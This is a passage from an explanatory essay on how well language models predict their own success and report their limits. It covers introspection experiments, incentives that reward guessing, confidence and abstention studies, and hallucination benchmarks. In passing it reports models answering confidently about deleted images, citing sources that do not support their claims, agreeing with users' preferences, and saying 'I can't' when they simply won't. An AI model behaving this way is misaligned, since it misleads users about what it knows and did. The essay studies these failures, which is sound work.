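Smaller models seem to be more overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their performance on two sets of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, was overconfident by 38 and 41 points.

### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

A model can accurately predict its own performance without self-knowledge. Similarly, a teacher who has seen many students take an exam can often predict which questions a new student will miss. To show that a model has some privileged access to itself, researchers have to compare its predictions with those of an outsider.

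In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour, using questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They trained both Llama 70B and GPT-4o on records of Llama's answers. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on its own behaviour and Llama scored 36.6 per cent. After further training changed how GPT-4o behaved, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, although nobody had told it about the change.

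Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. That would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the length of a response, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o predicting Llama's.

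Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model may predict itself well simply because its predictions about any model are close to its own behaviour. The fair comparison is with a nearly identical model, so the researchers tested 21 models with public weights, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

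Song and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. They found no such advantage. Their models hadn't been trained to predict their own behavior, whereas those of Binder and colleagues had, so both results may be right. But Binder and colleagues didn't test nearly identical models, so similarity could explain at least part of their result.

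To predict whether it will succeed, a model has to know whether its answer is right, not just what the answer will be. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to exam questions were correct. Each model judged its own answers about as well as the other model judged them.

The broadest comparison is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which tested models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It measured nine kinds of behaviour, including how a model's success varies by subject. The table shows how well different predictions of that success correlated with the measured rates, on average across the models. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

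| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual success |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| Its report about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| Its report about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.62 |
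| Other models' measured success | 0.83 |

Other models' failures are therefore a much better guide to where a model will fail than its own predictions. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in success is specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add little. But models predicted themselves poorly even where their behaviour differed much more. On two evaluations of agents that have to follow a company's policies, a model's predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22. The larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at predicting how their own behaviour differed.

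*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models had the advantage too, and they don't write out their reasoning before answering. A model may therefore have some information about why it gave an answer but little about whether the answer is right.

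### Noticing a planted concept

Comparing a model's predictions about itself with its behaviour doesn't show whether the model used its internal states to make them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this directly by changing those states and asking the model whether it detected a change.

To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations at one layer of the network while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, and then named the word correctly. A model that wrote the word first might have inferred the injection from its own text, much as the Nao robot learned about its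 pill by hearing itself speak.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. The model often missed weak injections, while strong ones made it produce garbled text or write only about the planted word. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it answer "yes" more often, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't seem to explain the result.

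In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in models with public weights. Before assistant training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. After that training, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8 per cent of injections at moderate strength. When the researchers removed an activation pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false claims to 7.3 per cent. This suggests that assistants learn to deny having internal states, even when they could report them.

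It is less clear what the models detect. Even with refusals removed, Gemma both noticed and named the concept only 24.1 per cent of the time. Macar and colleagues found that largely separate parts of the network handle noticing and naming. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with other public models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after their controls.

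*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a further criticism, that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. They may detect that something is odd without recognising that the oddity is in their own state. Even that could be useful, because a warning can help without identifying the fault. But no experimenter planted the bad reasoning behind an ordinary wrong answer, and the model may not detect anything odd in it.

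### A fixed amount of computation per token

A model can also fail because it does too little computation. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that this makes some tasks impossible for language models to carry out or check. A standard model represents each token as a list of d numbers and compares each token with the others, so processing N tokens takes roughly N² × d operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka gave a small Llama model different 17-token prompts, and it used 109,243,372,873 operations each time.

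"Hallucination Stations" states as a theorem that a language model will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N. The paper infers this from the time hierarchy theorem. It also argues that a second model can't check the first one's answer, since checking may take at least as long as doing the task.

The argument is right about a model that has to answer in one token. If a computation really needs more operations than one pass through the network provides, the model can't perform it in that pass, although it may guess or remember the answer. But their examples don't establish as much as they claim. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ steps, but writing the matrices in the prompt takes at least 2n² tokens. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³, so a single pass has enough operations.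 (Whether training has arranged them to multiply matrices is another matter.)

Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 routes to compare. But an exact method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is roughly 420 million steps, far below the Llama model's budget for 17 tokens. For 100 cities it is about 10^34, too many for any present computer. Other exact methods solve many cases of that size quickly, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case, so the difficulty isn't limited to language models.

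The more general reply is that a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token brings another pass through the network. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, for two reasons. One is that the basic operation remains the same. But a Turing machine also does only a small, fixed amount of work at each step, and it can compute anything computable because it can take more steps and keep notes on its tape. A model's written reasoning can serve as such notes.

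Their other reason is better. Models can produce only a limited number of tokens, and some tasks need more. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs from one peg to another takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, too many for most models to write out. But a model that can run programs can write a few lines of code that print them all. The computation then happens outside the network, where the limit on computation per token doesn't apply. Sikka and Sikka themselves accept that composite systems may overcome some of the limits of a single model.

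Recognising that a task is too long can be much easier than doing it. A model needs only the formula 2ⁿ − 1 to see that it can't list the moves for a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. The forecasting experiments don't show how often models recognise this, because they don't separate failures caused by too little computation from other failures. They do suggest that models have some sense of difficulty. In *Blind Spots*, every model lowered its forecasts on the harder set of tasks, though by less than its success rate fell. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tested 12 models on 38 tasks, found that models' answers about how much effort a task would take, or how able they were to do it, predicted success better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks.

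The limit on computation per token also affects the forecasts. In the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model had to reply with only a percentage, which takes a few tokens, whereas solving the task could take hundreds. The model could not work through the solution before answering, so it had to rely on how hard the problem looked, which an outside observer can judge just as well.

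## Whether language models report their limits honestly

A model that predicts its own success badly may still report its prediction faithfully. A report is honest if it matches the model's own assessment, and accurate if it matches the facts. Suppose someone asks a model whether it can solve an equation, and the model would fail. If its own assessment is that it can solve the equation, answering "yes" is honest but inaccurate.

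| The model's assessment | Its report | The report is |
|---|---|---|
| It can't solve the equation | "I can't solve this" | Honest and accurate |
| It can solve the equation | "I can solve this" | Honest but inaccurate |
| It can solve the equation | "I can't solve this" | Dishonest but accurate |
| It can't solve the equation | "I can solve this" | Dishonest and inaccurate |

"Dishonest" here means only that a model's report differs from its assessment, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. Better self-assessment would fix honest mistakes, but it would not correct a model that reports the opposite of its assessment.

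A language model's own assessment is hard to identify. Researchers can look at the probability the model gives its answer, ask it how confident it is, or search its activations for a pattern that correlates with confidence. These measures sometimes disagree, so whether a report counts as honest can depend on which one is used.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The changing answers suggest that the model gave none of these dates a high probability, so the honest answer would have been "I don't know".

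Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare this with sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model can serve as a sorter by accepting a statement if it generates that statement with probability above 1/N, where N is the number of possible errors. They imagine testing the sorter on a mixture in which half the statements are valid and appear as often as in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random.

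- An error that the sorter wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2N) of the test. The model generates it with probability above 1/N, which is more than twice as much.
- Suppose the sorter wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share q of the training text, and therefore q/2 of the test. A calibrated model also spends about a share q of its output on statements that the sorter rejects. If errors far outnumber valid statements, almost all of that output consists of errors.

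The model's error rate is therefore at least about twice the sorter's. No sorter can tell a stranger's birthday from the 364 other dates, so a model that only imitates text will get birthdays wrong even if the text contains no mistakes. This result extends Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem to training text that includes some "I don't know" answers.

Later training should teach the model to abstain in such cases. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because developers tune and select them by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing.

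Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and an error costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

With no penalty, the average score is p, the chance that the answer is right, so even a wild guess beats abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2. Answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. For a penalty of L points, the threshold is L/(1 + L). The 2025 paper pairs the 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

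*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in Nature) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models, citing system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes with new models. The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) gives OpenAI's percentages for such a pair. The last three columns show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

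| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks first if only correct answers count, although it made nearly three times as many errors as the other model. With a penalty of either size for errors, both models would have scored higher by never answering. But nobody had told them about a penalty, and guessing isn't dishonest on a test where everyone expects guesses.

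Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question should state how errors count. They tried this on four models, with and without a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the questions did not mention the scoring, their published scores imply roughly these percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Withheld with safeguard |
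|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed 30 errors per 100 questions at a cost of 7 right answers. That looks like a good trade, but a developer who wants the highest accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.)

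The models also abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, though not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

The experiment shows which scoring would favour a more cautious model. It doesn't show that hallucinations would become rarer if the popular tests changed, since that depends on how developers respond. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be, so in ordinary use the model has to estimate this.

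### Whether confidence controls abstention

A model might abstain because its confidence is low, or only because the question resembles ones it has learned to avoid. In a Google DeepMind study, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. It got 63.7 per cent right. When they added a fifth option, abstaining, and urged the model to be cautious, it abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, answered 30.0 per cent correctly and got 13.4 per cent wrong.

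Abstention removed 22.9 errors per 100 questions, but also 33.7 right answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-4o's score would fall from 27.4 to 16.6 per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points, it would rise from −45.2 to −10.2. So this much caution makes sense only if the penalty for errors is high. The prompt may have caused some of this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

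GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, wording or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained 28.2 per cent of the time. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent.

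This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers ranked the questions by how far Gemma's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the abstain option, so the pattern could partly represent a tendency to choose that option. Their statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, which doesn't fully separate confidence from that tendency.

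The change in behaviour was also only weakly related to correctness. When Gemma answered only a third of the questions, 59.2 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7 per cent when it answered 93 per cent of them. Its activations just before answering predicted correctness only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59). Gemma's abstentions were therefore fairly honest, since they followed its confidence, but often inaccurate because its confidence predicted correctness poorly.

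Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings correlated only loosely with the probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and were worse at predicting which answers were right. Yet both measures helped to predict when a model would abstain. A model may thus have more than one assessment of the same answer, and it is not obvious which one an honest report should match.

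Finally, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46 per cent. Gemma abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent, and the instruction worked only after the researchers reworded it.

According to Naru News, Anthropic found in 2025 that one of its models has a circuit that produces "I don't know" by default, and that a signal for familiar names switches it off. The model therefore answers questions about a famous basketball player but says it doesn't know when asked about an unfamiliar name.

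The model can give a wrong answer when it recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, it named a famous paper that he hadn't written. Anthropic's researchers think that at least some hallucinations arise this way. If so, the model's internal signal tracks whether the name is familiar, rather than whether the model has the requested fact. Familiarity is often a good substitute, but it fails on the questions where a confident answer sounds most plausible.

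### Training models to admit uncertainty

One approach tries to prevent overconfidence before a network has learned anything. A team led by Se-Bum Paik at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) identified the network's random initial settings as a possible cause. According to NDTV, the team briefly trains the network on random noise before showing it real data. Noise contains nothing to recognise, so this should teach the network to start with low confidence. NDTV reports that accuracy and the ability to recognise uncertainty both improved, but it gives no figures and mentions only self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as uses, so the report provides little evidence about language models. The method also doesn't determine when a network should abstain, so the number of answers withheld depends on a threshold that somebody sets afterwards.

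Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The simplest version rewards right answers, penalises errors and gives nothing for abstaining, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues recommend. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this fixes the model's tolerance for risk. A model trained with a 3-point penalty for errors will abstain too often in a pub quiz and may answer medical questions when it should abstain.

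Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to state its confidence along with each answer. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is that score minus the square of the difference between the score and the stated confidence.

- If the model states 60 per cent, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
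- If it states 90 per cent, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.
- If it states 100 per cent, the average penalty is 0.4.

The model does best by stating the true probability. It doesn't have to withhold doubtful answers, because it can label them as doubtful. But somebody still has to decide which answers are good enough to use.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right* trains models to follow a confidence target in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 90 per cent sure". An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to make models behave differently for different targets.

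Even a perfectly calibrated model withholds more right answers as its confidence target rises. Suppose it faces 100 questions and is 95 per cent sure of its answers to 40 of them, 70 per cent sure of 30 and 30 per cent sure of the rest. If it answers everything, it gets about 68 right and 32 wrong. With a target of 50 per cent, it gets about 59 right and 11 wrong. With a target of 90 per cent, it gets about 38 right and 2 wrong, but it withholds about 30 answers that would have been right. Better training can help the model separate right answers from wrong ones, but as long as some of its answers are uncertain, withholding more of them to avoid errors will also withhold some that are right.

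In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called "confessions". After giving its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards this report for honesty alone, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. A wrong answer still reaches the user, who has to read the confession to learn that it is wrong. A confession also can't reveal an error the model has no sign of, so the method improves honesty more directly than accuracy.

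### Measured rates of abstention and error

Developers choose which results to put in their system cards, so independent tests are a useful check. The company Artificial Analysis tests many models on AA-Omniscience, which covers more than 40 topics. When the test launched, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, out of those it doesn't answer correctly, rather than the percentage of all its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest score on its list, and Live in the Future gives the model's hallucination rate as 86 per cent. So for every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and abstained on only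 about 6.

The same site lists rates of 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, and Artificial Analysis measured 17 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20. But a low rate doesn't make a model useful, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in another list from Artificial Analysis, at 1 per cent.

Newer models may combine low hallucination rates with more knowledge. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2 per cent for an unreleased Google model and describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. This would be a striking improvement, but it rests on a single news report.

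Researchers in Switzerland and Germany used the HalluHard benchmark to test language models in longer conversations, starting from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent without web search.

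The researchers also checked the sources that the models cited. On research questions, web search reduced the share of faulty references from Claude from 38.6 to 7 per cent. But in 29.5 per cent of cases, the cited source still didn't support the claim. A citation implies that the model found the claim in that source, so in these cases the model misreported its grounds. Readers will rarely notice this if the source exists.

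UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a later analysis that retested 50 known faults on 20 models and was not peer reviewed. The newest models almost never invented references, but they were more likely than before to approve of users' preferences. A model that tends to agree with people may also agree that it can do what they ask.

### What "I can't do this" tells a user

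GPT-4o's results show that an abstention can reveal little about whether the model would have answered correctly. By the figures above, about 60 per cent of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 69 per cent of those it gave. The comparison is approximate because some of its answers changed between the two rounds.

The absence of a refusal can be even weaker evidence about a model's limits. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites OpenAI's own tests, in which testers deleted images and the model o3 still answered questions about them 86.7 per cent of the time. The model only had to notice that the image was missing, which required no difficult self-assessment. Hetzscholdt suggests that developers tolerate such behaviour because users notice and criticise a refusal, while an invented answer looks like success.

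A language model may also answer "I can't" to a request it could easily carry out, because developers train models to refuse some harmful requests. That answer is not honest, even when refusing is right. The model could honestly answer "I won't help with that" instead.

A model's "I can't" usually means only that the model has not found an answer so far, as with the machine that gives up on a dosage question, and not that the task is impossible for it. A different wording, a missing document or a tool for running programs may change the result. If errors are easy to detect, as with a program that comes with good tests, it makes sense to have the model try anyway. If an error could go unnoticed and do harm, it is safer to accept the refusal and look for an answer elsewhere.

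Users can check whether a model's answer is a guess by asking the same question in several new conversations. DeepSeek's three different dates for the same birthday would have shown that it was guessing. Matching answers are weaker evidence that a model knows, because it can repeat the same mistake. With the safeguard of Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 70 of every 100 questions, and 9 of those answers were still wrong. For an uploaded file, a better check is to ask for an exact quotation and look it up in the original.
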